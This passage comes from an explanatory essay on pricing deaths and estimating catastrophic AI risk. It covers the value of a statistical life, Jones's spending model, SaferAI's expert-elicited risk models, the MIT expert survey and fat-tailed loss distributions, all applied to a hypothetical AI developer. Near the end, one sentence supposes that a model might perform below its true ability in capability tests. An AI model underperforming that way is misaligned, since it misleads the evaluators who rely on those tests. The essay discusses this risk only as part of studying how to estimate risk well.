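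Economists at Resources for the Future disagree. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that reviewers had repeatedly approved its methods. It adds that the agency still gives compliance costs in dollars, although those are uncertain too. This last objection is the strongest. Uncertainty is a good reason to widen a range, but leaving the entry blank in effect sets it to zero. Britain still publishes costs per ton of air pollution, which its environment department has just updated (Defra 2025). Outside economists also still put a price on American deaths. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that completed and proposed rollbacks of emissions rules will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050.

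A risk officer at an AI company could easily repeat the EPA's omission. If the example developer left out the dollar value of the deaths because it was uncertain, its second account would show the attack as a $40 billion loss.

### The example at $10 million a life

| Scenario | Deaths | Total harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | $300 million | $30 million |
| Attack using the model | 10,000 | $140 billion | $140 million |
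| Human extinction | 8 billion | $80 quadrillion | $800 billion |

The deaths add $100 billion to the attack's $40 billion of damage. Extinction, which ranked last when the developer counted only its own losses, now ranks first by a factor of more than 5,000. Its expected yearly cost is 16 times the developer's equity.

The $40 million safeguard would halve the chance of the attack. It is a bad purchase for shareholders, but it saves $70 million a year when harm to the public is counted, so the developer should buy it.

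Using other official values for a life would change these totals but not their order. At the transport department's $14.2 million a life, the attack costs $182 billion. At $1 million, the OECD's figure for poorer countries, it costs $50 billion, and the safeguard no longer pays for itself. If about 1.4 billion people are valued at $8 million each and everyone else at $1 million, extinction costs roughly $18 quadrillion, or $180 billion a year.

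### Why the price fails for large risks

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death. The EPA notes that its rules typically cut a person's yearly risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000. For larger risks, the most a person would pay to avoid the danger (willingness to pay) diverges from the least they would take to put up with it (willingness to accept).

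In a simple model, a person has lifetime wealth of $2 million. Being alive with wealth w is worth 1 − m/w, and death is worth zero. The constant m is $333,000, the wealth at which this person would be indifferent between living and dying. Their VSL is therefore $10 million. They would pay at most $10 million × r ÷ (1 + 5r) to avoid a risk of death r, and would demand at least $10 million × r ÷ (1 − 6r) to accept it.

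| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay | Least they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $95,000 | $106,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $667,000 | $2.5 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.4 million | No sum is enough |
| Certain death | $10 million | $1.7 million | No sum is enough |

A person can pay no more than they own to avoid a risk of death, but the compensation they would require to accept one has no such limit. In this model, no amount of money is enough once the risk reaches one in six. Other assumptions would change that threshold, but under any of them money is of little use to a person after death.

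Whether to measure willingness to pay or willingness to accept depends on who has the right to decide. If a developer is entitled to release its model, the public must pay for safety, so willingness to pay is the natural measure. Willingness to accept is the right measure if people are entitled not to be exposed, because the developer must then obtain their consent. In theory the two measures agree closely for small risks, but people in surveys often demand far more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it.

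In the example, each person's yearly chance of dying in the extinction scenario is 1 in 100,000, which is well within the range where VSL works. Eight billion people paying $100 each gives the same $800 billion a year, so that figure has some basis, at least if everyone were as rich as an American. The $80 quadrillion has much less, because it is about 800 years of the world's economic output and nobody could pay or receive it. But FAIR requires the analyst to enter the size of a loss separately from its frequency, so the analysis has to use the $80 quadrillion.

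### Broome's objection

John Broome, an economist who later became a moral philosopher, objected to the whole procedure in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). Suppose a public project is certain to kill one person, and nobody knows who. Each citizen might accept a modest sum for a small share of the risk, so the project passes a cost-benefit test. If officials learned the victim's name in advance, that person would refuse any sum and the project would fail. The cases differ only in what the officials know, and Broome did not think ignorance of the victim's identity could make the death acceptable.

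Other economists replied that public decisions always rest on incomplete information, and that people accept a small risk of death whenever they drive. A policy that treated every foreseeable death as infinitely costly would forbid most roads. But this reply does not remove the unfairness that troubled Broome, because the person who dies never agreed to die.

His argument applies most directly to air pollution, where some people are nearly certain to die but nobody knows who. It applies less directly to extinction, because everyone would die together and the 1-in-100,000 chance accurately describes each person's risk. The attack falls between the two, because both the event and its victims are uncertain.

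Extinction raises a different problem with compensation. According to the EPA, a policy passes a cost-benefit test when the winners could, in principle, compensate the losers and leave everyone better off. The winners from an AI release could compensate the losers for extinction only in advance, because nobody would be left to pay afterward.

### Whether one disaster is worse than many accidents

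Multiplying deaths by a constant price treats an attack that kills 10,000 people once in 1,000 years as equal to ten separate deaths every year. Many people feel that the single disaster is worse. An analyst can express that by raising the number of deaths to an exponent slightly above one, but the result is very sensitive to the exponent chosen. With an exponent of 1.2, the attack counts as about 63,000 deaths and costs $670 million a year. Extinction then costs about $77 trillion a year, roughly three-quarters of the world's output.

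The decision analyst Ralph Keeney found in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that such aversion to catastrophe conflicts with a preference for sharing risks fairly. Suppose that under one policy, one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, while under another, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The second policy seems fairer, but it carries a 25% chance that both people die, which cannot happen under the first.

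Evidence about public attitudes is also mixed. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes (1995) found that respondents valued preventing a death on the London Underground about 50% more than preventing one on the roads. Their reasons had more to do with passengers' lack of control than with the number who might die at once.

Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1984) argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that no formula based on deaths alone could work, because an accident also matters for what it reveals about future danger. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths but changed the prospects of the nuclear industry. An attack that used an AI model would similarly show people that others could repeat it.

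This is a better reason for giving the attack extra weight than a general dislike of large numbers, because it leads the analyst to consider consequences that the death count omits, such as overwhelmed hospitals, panic, closed borders or a war. The $40 billion covers only damage from the attack itself. If fear afterwards reduced world output by 0.1% for a year, the loss would be about $100 billion, as much as the dollar value of the deaths. An analyst can add such losses as separate entries without inventing an exponent.

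The $80 quadrillion figure for extinction gives no weight to people who would have been born later, because VSL measures what living people will pay for their own safety. Adding one future generation of the same size at the same price would double the figure. Adding all later generations would require deciding how many to count and how much each one matters.

### Jones's estimate of what to spend

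In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates what reducing the risk is worth without counting future generations. He starts with the usual value of $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each American. That is more than a year's economic output per person, about $85,000. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, spending 5–10% of income each year might be reasonable, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

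Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans in effect spent nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), in lost economic activity, to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19. Jones concedes that the comparison is limited because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to spend. He and two colleagues had earlier estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%.

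His model takes AI development as given, unlike his earlier work on how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. A typical person has income y and spends x of it on reducing a danger that arrives once, after about ten years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the benefit from consumption today, δ(x) the remaining chance of extinction, V the value of life afterwards, and β a discount for delay. At the best level of spending, the share of income s that goes to safety satisfies

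s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If remaining life is worth $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, v is about 180. With an η of just 0.01 and a 1% risk, the answer is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

For a fuller estimate, Jones assumes that half of the 1% risk is removable and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. A straight-line approximation from the same inputs gives about 40% of GDP, because it ignores that each further dollar spent is a greater sacrifice as consumption falls and removes less risk. Simply multiplying a large risk by a price can produce the same kind of error.

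The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

- 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%
- 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable
- 7.2% if a year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of the removable risk
- 29.5% if the person also cares about one future generation

Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the time until the danger arrives. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. The average rose to 18.4% with concern for one future generation, and to 20.7% if the risk could be as high as 10%.

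These percentages depend on Jones's assumptions, and nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given budget would remove. His more robust finding is that a selfish population would spend heavily if the risk were around 1% and spending reduced it reasonably well. The risk in the example developer's scenario is much lower, since a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is about 0.01% over ten years, a hundredth of Jones's baseline. Even at 0.1%, with his other assumptions unchanged, the optimal amount to spend is zero.

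That result is compatible with an expected harm of $800 billion a year. Eliminating the risk could be worth at most that much, but the right amount to spend depends on how much risk each dollar removes. Jones models society-wide spending that takes effect slowly. A developer that could halve the same risk with a $1 billion safeguard should buy it, because it would save the public an expected $400 billion a year.

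### Posner and Johnson on pricing the end of the world

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, had priced extinction two decades earlier in *Catastrophe* (2004). One example was a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which a few people feared might produce a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure, and assumed a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million. The expected cost was therefore $60 million a year, enough to make the experiment's costs appear to exceed its benefits. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $10 million would raise the expected cost to $8 billion a year at the same probability.

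In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson was much less confident that courts could use such sums. He examined attempts to stop Europe's Large Hadron Collider, which opponents feared would create a black hole, and titled one part of the article "The Cost-Benefit Formula Blows Up".

A formula that Posner himself set out as a judge in 1986 shows the problem. A court should grant a preliminary injunction, an order that halts an activity before trial, if

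P × harm to the plaintiff > (1 − P) × harm to the defendant

where P is the probability that the plaintiff is right. Suppose an injunction would cost the laboratory $900 million, about its yearly budget at the time. With extinction at Posner's $600 trillion, the judge should stop the collider if the danger has a probability above about 1 in 670,000. At $80 quadrillion, the threshold falls to about 1 in 89 million. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough, and anyone with a frightening theory could stop any experiment.

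No judge could distinguish between such probabilities. Johnson observes that every available expert had a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in not being killed by a black hole. He proposes that courts instead examine the quality of the safety assessment by asking whether the theory behind it might be defective, whether the scientists might have made mistakes, and whether credulity, neglect or bias could have affected their conclusions. No court tried this, because the cases failed on jurisdiction before reaching the merits.

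Johnson's criticism is persuasive for a single court order, where the outcome depends on an arbitrary price and an unknowable probability. Posner's arithmetic is still useful for showing how small a probability must be before one can safely ignore it. Johnson expected artificially intelligent machines to raise similar cases, and an AI developer's board could ask its safety team his questions before accepting a figure of 1 in 100,000.

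### What happens when a company prices deaths

The best-known corporate price for a death comes from a 1973 Ford memo. Ford's analysts considered a change costing $11 per vehicle that would reduce fires after rollovers. They estimated that it would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles. They valued these losses at $200,000 a death, $67,000 an injury and $700 a vehicle, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. Fitting the change to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million, so it failed the cost-benefit test.

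The memo covered American cars and light trucks generally, though it became notorious as proof that Ford had knowingly let people burn in its Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Ford had prepared it for the safety regulator, using the regulator's own $200,000 figure, which counted mainly lost earnings and other costs of an accident. The fire protection would have been worth buying if a death were valued at more than about $690,000, or a little over $5 million in today's money, and every current US figure is well above that.

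In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested how jurors react to such calculations. Nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service read about a car company whose faulty electrical design caused fatal fires. Some groups read that the company had done no cost-benefit analysis. Others read that it had compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives at risk and decided against the repair. In these versions, the company valued each life at either $800,000, in line with court awards, or $3 million, an official VSL.

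The mock jurors punished the company more heavily when it had done the analysis, and more heavily still when it had used the higher price. The median punitive award was about $3.5 million against the company that used $800,000 and about $10 million against the one that used $3 million. Viscusi suggests that the larger number served as an anchor, since jurors who wanted to punish the company looked for a sum above the one it had already considered. The mock jurors read a short description, whereas a real jury hears evidence and deliberates. But a company's lawyers might reasonably conclude from the experiment that it is safer not to write anything down.

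Viscusi wants to reverse that incentive. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), written after General Motors recalled millions of cars with defective ignition switches, he proposes that companies use the government's VSL in their safety analyses and that the law protect them when they do. He also wants regulators to base penalties on the same figure, so that companies would gain nothing by undervaluing lives.

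For the example developer, an official VSL would set the dollar value of the attack's 10,000 deaths, so managers could not choose a convenient one. It would not shield the company from a jury without the legal protection Viscusi proposes. If the safeguard cost $80 million a year instead of $40 million, the board would reject it because it would cost more than the $70 million it saves, and the developer's own records would show that the board had declined to prevent an average of five deaths a year.

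## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

The case for the $40 million safeguard assumes that the attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. An engineer can check the 10% chance of an outage against past failures at cloud providers, but nobody has yet used an AI model to kill 10,000 people, so there is no past frequency for the attack. The absence of such attacks is weak evidence of how likely they are. Chatbots have been in wide use for roughly four years, and even if the chance of an attack were 50% a year, there would be a 6% chance of seeing none in that time.

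Nuclear engineers face the same difficulty with reactor accidents. They split a rare accident into smaller events that are easier to judge, and ask experts to estimate the probabilities that cannot be calculated from records. AI researchers have begun to use this approach.

### A scenario tree for the attack

An analyst can start from the harm and work back to everything that must happen first (fault tree analysis), or start from a first event and follow its possible consequences forward (event tree analysis). A simple tree for the attack might look like this, with invented numbers:

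| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year by groups that want to use the developer's model | 1 |
| The group gets useful help despite the model's safeguards | 20% |
| It obtains the materials it needs | 25% |
| It avoids detection until the attack | 20% |
| The attack works on the planned scale | 10% |

Multiplying the five figures gives 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 a year. If a group can complete a step in either of two independent ways, with chances of success p₁ and p₂, its chance of completing the step is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A group with a 15% chance of buying the materials and a 12% chance of stealing them has about a 25% chance of getting them.

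The tree also shows which step a precaution affects. The $40 million safeguard could halve the risk by cutting the chance of useful help from 20% to 10%. The developer can test this by paying people to try to get past the safeguard.

Multiplying averages can give a badly wrong result when the steps share a cause. Suppose one group in ten is highly skilled, with chances of 70%, 65% and 55% on the last three steps, while the other groups have chances of 20%, 15% and 5%. The averages are still 25%, 20% and 10%, but the yearly chance of the attack is now about 1 in 190, because the skilled groups are far more likely to get through all three steps. Analysts can avoid this error by estimating the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded. They can also draw a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which events depend on which others. Here, an arrow would run from "skill" to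 each of the three steps, so new evidence about skill would change all three estimates.

### Getting numbers from experts

The French non-profit SaferAI has set out the fullest version of this approach for AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first estimate the risk without AI, using incident reports and past frequencies where they exist. They then ask experts how much an AI system of a given ability would change each step.

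The experts follow a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. The group then discusses its reasons and takes questions from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Afterwards, each expert revises their estimates alone. The experts also do calibration exercises, since many know their subject well but have little practice with probabilities. A person is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

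To check the process, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a security specialist for review, and he objected to all three. The test shows only that one reviewer could spot planted errors, which is much easier than knowing the correct probabilities.

### SaferAI's cyberattack models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model estimates the expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

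One model covers criminals who break into a small business, steal its data, lock its computers and demand a ransom. Of the 43 security experts the researchers invited, nine agreed to estimate how AI would change this scenario. They tied their estimates to two benchmarks, one made of hacking-contest puzzles and the other of real software flaws. For each of the model's ten factors, each expert considered five tasks of rising difficulty and estimated the factor's value if that task were the hardest an AI system could reliably do. Each expert gave a range and a written reason for all 50 estimates. The benchmark score is an input to the calculation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability is a source of risk and does not measure the harm that follows.

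The other eight models would have needed far more expert time, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five fictional security specialists. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected losses. The estimates were higher still for a system that could solve every benchmark task, and these higher estimates are more relevant now that the 2025 level is well out of date.

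Both groups gave estimates for the ransomware scenario, where the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack differed much more, with the simulated estimates up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so halving the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack cuts the total to an eighth.

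Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They also acknowledge that the curves show uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not the chance of a very large loss in a single year. The example developer's limit applies to that chance. Suppose experts are 90% sure that the attack's expected harm to the public is between $14 million and $1.4 billion a year. That whole range is below $2 billion, but the attack itself would cost $140 billion.

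### The MIT survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, that asked experts directly about catastrophe. The survey recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk within their expertise, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm.

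A harm counted as "catastrophic", the top level, if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. By the experts' average estimates, 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if nobody added new safeguards. The estimate was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. With cost-effective safeguards, both fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

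A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, or 46 times the annual chance of the attack in the example. The two are not directly comparable, because the survey covers every AI system in the world and several kinds of harm. The attack would not have counted as catastrophic on the survey's scale. Its 10,000 deaths are one level lower, and its $40 billion of damage falls in a gap between "severe" losses of up to $10 billion and catastrophic ones above $100 billion. The researchers created the gap when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion, after pilot tests showed that some risks already do more damage than that each year.

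The definition also treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 a life, which is a hundredth of the value used in the example. The researchers concede that their thresholds may not match across types of harm. A 10% chance of catastrophe in this survey could therefore mostly reflect expected financial losses, so it does not imply a 10% chance of mass death.

The figures cannot be combined either. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against calculating such a total. In the same release, Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the study, says that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat 10% risks as intolerable. That comparison is shaky because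 engineers in those industries can base their estimates partly on component failure records, while Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

The panel may also overestimate the risk. Some members nominated themselves, all rated only the risks they specialise in, and the researchers did not select them for accuracy in forecasting. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Much of the difference between those estimates and the panel's comes from the definition of catastrophe, since one tournament required 800 million deaths. Some of it probably comes from who made the forecasts, because research on long-range forecasts has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Members of the MIT panel also disagreed with each other about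 severity, most of all about the probability of catastrophe.

### What a hundredfold disagreement does to the example

Suppose two experts whom the board trusts equally put the yearly chance of the attack at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

| Yearly chance | Expected harm to the public | Yearly saving from the $40 million safeguard | Chance that the attack costs the developer over $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
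| 1 in 10,000 | $14 million | $7 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $140 million | $70 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | $1.4 billion | $700 million | 1% |

Most of the money spent on the safeguard is wasted if the first expert's estimate is right, but the safeguard is worth more than 17 times its cost if the second's is. Under the second estimate, the risk of the attack alone uses up the board's entire 1% allowance, so adding the 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction would put the developer just over its limit.

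The expected harm depends on how the two experts' estimates are averaged. The ordinary average of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 200, which makes the expected harm $707 million a year. The geometric average, which takes the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten, is 1 in 1,000 and gives $140 million. If the board thinks that either expert could be right, the ordinary average is correct for expected harm. SaferAI's simulations in effect use it, since they draw all their inputs from one randomly chosen expert at a time. The geometric average makes more sense if both experts are making noisy guesses at the same quantity and their errors tend to cancel. If a risk officer reports only "1 in 1,000", the board won't know that the officer chose the geometric average.

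### Imagining scenarios before pricing them

A tree can include only the scenarios somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual failing the Lucretius problem, a term from the writer Nassim Taleb for the tendency to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

They take an exercise in terrorism insurance as their example of how to do better. The US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. No such attack has happened, but the detail let insurers work out which policies they would have to pay out on.

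Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this routinely for AI. One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including the points at which somebody could have prevented it. A group of underwriters estimates its probability and cost. An agency combines those estimates with data on events that have occurred, publishes the result, and commissions the next account. The writers and underwriters are kept separate so that enthusiasm for a good story doesn't raise its estimated probability.

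They also calculate what an analyst loses by not speculating. If the analyst would have noticed a scenario unaided with probability π, and the scenario has yearly frequency λ and average loss ξ, the expected harm missing from the analysis is

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If the example developer's analyst had a 30% chance of thinking of the attack, the analyst would omit an average of 70% of the $140 million, or $98 million a year. An analyst who followed the Open Group's advice to avoid speculative scenarios might omit the full $140 million.

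The formula assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average, which is the hardest condition to meet. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers had to estimate only losses, which are easier to estimate than probabilities. The chance of a bomb on that exact corner at that hour is close to zero, so the underwriters would have to judge how many similar attacks the scenario represents. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. The proposal is therefore a good way to fill in missing scenarios, but it is doubtful that it would correct bad probabilities.

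### The dispute over false precision

Critics object that such numbers look like measurements but are guesses. The EPA gave a similar reason when it stopped pricing deaths from air pollution. Carpenter and colleagues describe a deeper version of the problem, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty. Probabilities have to be divided among a complete list of outcomes, and nobody can write that list for advanced AI. In practice, managers also forget the range around an estimate once "0.1%" is in a spreadsheet. A developer that produces its own estimates can keep adjusting them until they fall within its risk limit.

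The usual reply is that a decision implies an estimate even when the board refuses to give one. The $40 million safeguard pays for itself if the yearly chance of the attack is above 1 in 1,750. A board that calls the chance unknowable and then rejects the safeguard as too expensive has acted as if the chance were lower than that. The directors would do better to ask their experts whether the chance is that low.

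Numerical estimates can also be checked against later losses, as in FAIR. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in cybercrime losses and losses then stayed flat, Murray and colleagues would review the model. They also hope to record predictions before controlled trials that compare attackers with and without AI help.

This kind of feedback works for ransomware, which is common, but much less well for catastrophes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which some forecasters and methods reliably beat the baseline. But forecasters could build those track records only because the questions had answers within a reasonable time. The same study recommends testing AI forecasters on events 6 to 24 months away, but says nobody yet knows how to apply the resulting track records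 to more distant events.

Even a good forecasting record is almost no evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. Most tournaments use the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. If the true chance of an event is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 100,000 does worse by an average of one millionth of a point. Saying 50% when the truth is 60% worsens the score by 10,000 times as much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) therefore warns that no amount of skill with very rare events can make up for weakness on questions near 50%. Waiting to see what happens provides little evidence either. A century without an attack has a 90% chance if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and a 99.9% chance if it is 1 in 100,000, so it would barely help to tell which figure is right.

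A forecaster's reputation can mislead because people tend to check forecasts after a disaster, when whoever predicted it looks wise. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) notes that forecasters who always predict calamity can therefore seem more accurate than skilled ones.

The reply about hidden numbers is convincing for decisions such as buying the safeguard, where the board has to decide anyway and only needs to know whether the chance is likely to be above or below 1 in 1,750. It is much weaker as a defence of the dollar limit. A developer that reports a 0.1% chance of losing more than $2 billion is claiming to be safely within a limit of 1%. The developer cannot support that claim if credible experts put the chance anywhere from 0.01% to 1%.

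### Signs of a bad estimate

A narrow range around the estimated probability of a rare event is a warning sign, and it tends to make the expected harm too low. If an expert's middle estimate for the attack is 1 in 1,000 and the 90% range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the mean of a log-normal distribution with those values is about 1 in 375, because the high values outweigh the low ones. Using only the middle estimate would remove more than 60% of the expected harm. Narrow ranges had a similar effect in SaferAI's models, where AI appeared to reduce the risk in two of the nine scenarios, partly because the simulated experts had given narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI. Some of the human experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group, as a person unsure of the answer should, but others barely did.

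Missing scenarios are harder to spot, but an analyst can check how the model accounts for them. A standard Bayesian network can include a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm occurs by a route nobody listed. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity, which amounts to assuming that the list is complete. Too much detail in a tree can also make the estimate too low. If each of ten steps has a 50% chance, the chance of all ten is about 1 in 1,000, so an analyst can make almost any event look unlikely by adding steps that an attacker might find a way around.

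Estimates drawn only from past incidents have a similar bias. SaferAI chose scenarios partly because they had been common before, and Murray and colleagues defend this by arguing that new kinds of attack are likely to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This approach is reasonable for a yearly ransomware budget, but it would produce an estimate of zero for the attack in the example.

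An estimate should change when the facts behind it change. For one factor in SaferAI's ransomware model, an expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. In another case, an expert's figure was a third of the starting value, and the researchers suspect the expert had ignored that value. A reviewer can catch errors like these one at a time, but a flaw in the capability tests would be harder to catch because every scenario uses their results. If a model performed below its true ability in those tests, all the estimates would be too low, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

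## Losses dominated by rare extremes

The scenario tree assumed a single size of attack, with 10,000 deaths and $40 billion of damage. A real attack might kill ten people or ten million, so an analyst also has to estimate how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows. For some kinds of loss, that rate affects the average loss more than everything that happens in ordinary years.

### Thin and fat tails

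The tail of a distribution covers its largest values. In a thin-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare so quickly that they hardly affect the average. Adding the tallest person alive to a group of a thousand adults would raise their average height by about a millimetre. In a fat-tailed distribution, extremes are common enough to dominate the total. Adding one billionaire to the same group would probably multiply its average wealth several times.

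The simplest fat-tailed distribution is the Pareto. If m is the smallest loss that the analyst counts, the chance that an event costs more than x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The tail exponent α determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. A loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare if α is 2, but only ten times as rare if α is 1. Suppose m is $10 million. The chance that an event costs more than $100 billion is 1 in 100 million at α = 2, 1 in 10,000 at α = 1, and about 1 in 250 at α = 0.6.

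The average loss per event is the area under the curve of these probabilities, so an analyst can add it up in layers, as an insurer would. The table shows each layer's contribution in millions of dollars.

| Layer of loss | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 9 | 23 | 38 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.9 | 23 | 95 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 0.09 | 23 | 238 |
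| $10 billion to $100 billion | 0.009 | 23 | 599 |
| Total up to $100 billion | 20 | 102 | 980 |

At α = 2, each layer adds a tenth as much as the one before, and the total comes to $20 million. For any α above 1, the total is αm/(α − 1). At α = 1, each layer is ten times as wide as the last but losses are a tenth as likely to reach it, so every layer adds the same $23 million and the total grows without limit. Below 1, each layer adds more than the last. The theoretical average is therefore infinite whenever α is 1 or less. Each individual loss is still finite, but the average of past losses never settles, because sooner or later a new record loss pushes it up again.

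### How the cap decides the average

Real losses do have a maximum. If C is the most that an event can cost, and α is not exactly 1, the average becomes

m + m/(1 − α) × [(C/m)^(1−α) − 1]

At α = 0.6, a cap of $100 billion gives an average loss of about $980 million per event. A cap of $50 billion, the most the example developer's shareholders can lose, gives $740 million. If the analyst counts everyone's losses up to extinction, priced earlier at $80 quadrillion, the average is about $230 billion, and more than 99% of it comes from losses above $100 billion. If lives in poorer countries are instead valued at $1 million, extinction costs $18 quadrillion and the average falls to about $126 billion. At α = 2, the average is $20 million under all of these caps.

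When losses have a fat tail, the answer depends largely on the cap chosen. Here that choice depends on whose losses count and what a life is worth, and more data on past losses would not settle either question.

The example's scenarios have this shape. From the outage to the attack, the harm to the public grows by a factor of 467 while the yearly probability falls by a factor of 100, which gives an exponent of about 0.75. From the attack to extinction, the exponent is about 0.35. These exponents follow from invented probabilities, but they are why extinction dominates the example's average annual loss to the public.

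The usual advice to share risks can also fail when losses have fat tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reviews results on diversification and risk sharing that no longer hold when the average loss is infinite, and warns that even expected shortfall, a measure that bank regulators use, may then be infinite. Suppose five developers face independent losses and agree to split them equally. At α = 2, sharing cuts each developer's chance of a given very large loss to about a fifth. At α = 0.6, it nearly doubles that chance, because each developer is now exposed to five possible disasters and a fifth of a huge loss is still huge. A cap low enough to bind would restore the benefit of sharing.

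### What studies of cyber losses have found

The earliest estimates used counts of stolen records. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, examined 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. They found a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for events with more than about 70,000 stolen identities. The exponent stayed the same as the number of events surged, and it did not differ between companies, schools, governments and medical institutions. At that exponent, doubling the observation period multiplies the total number of stolen identities by about 2.6, even if events become no more frequent.

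In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) studied a larger dataset of 619 breaches, each of more than 50,000 records. Their estimates suggested an even fatter tail, with the exponent falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015.

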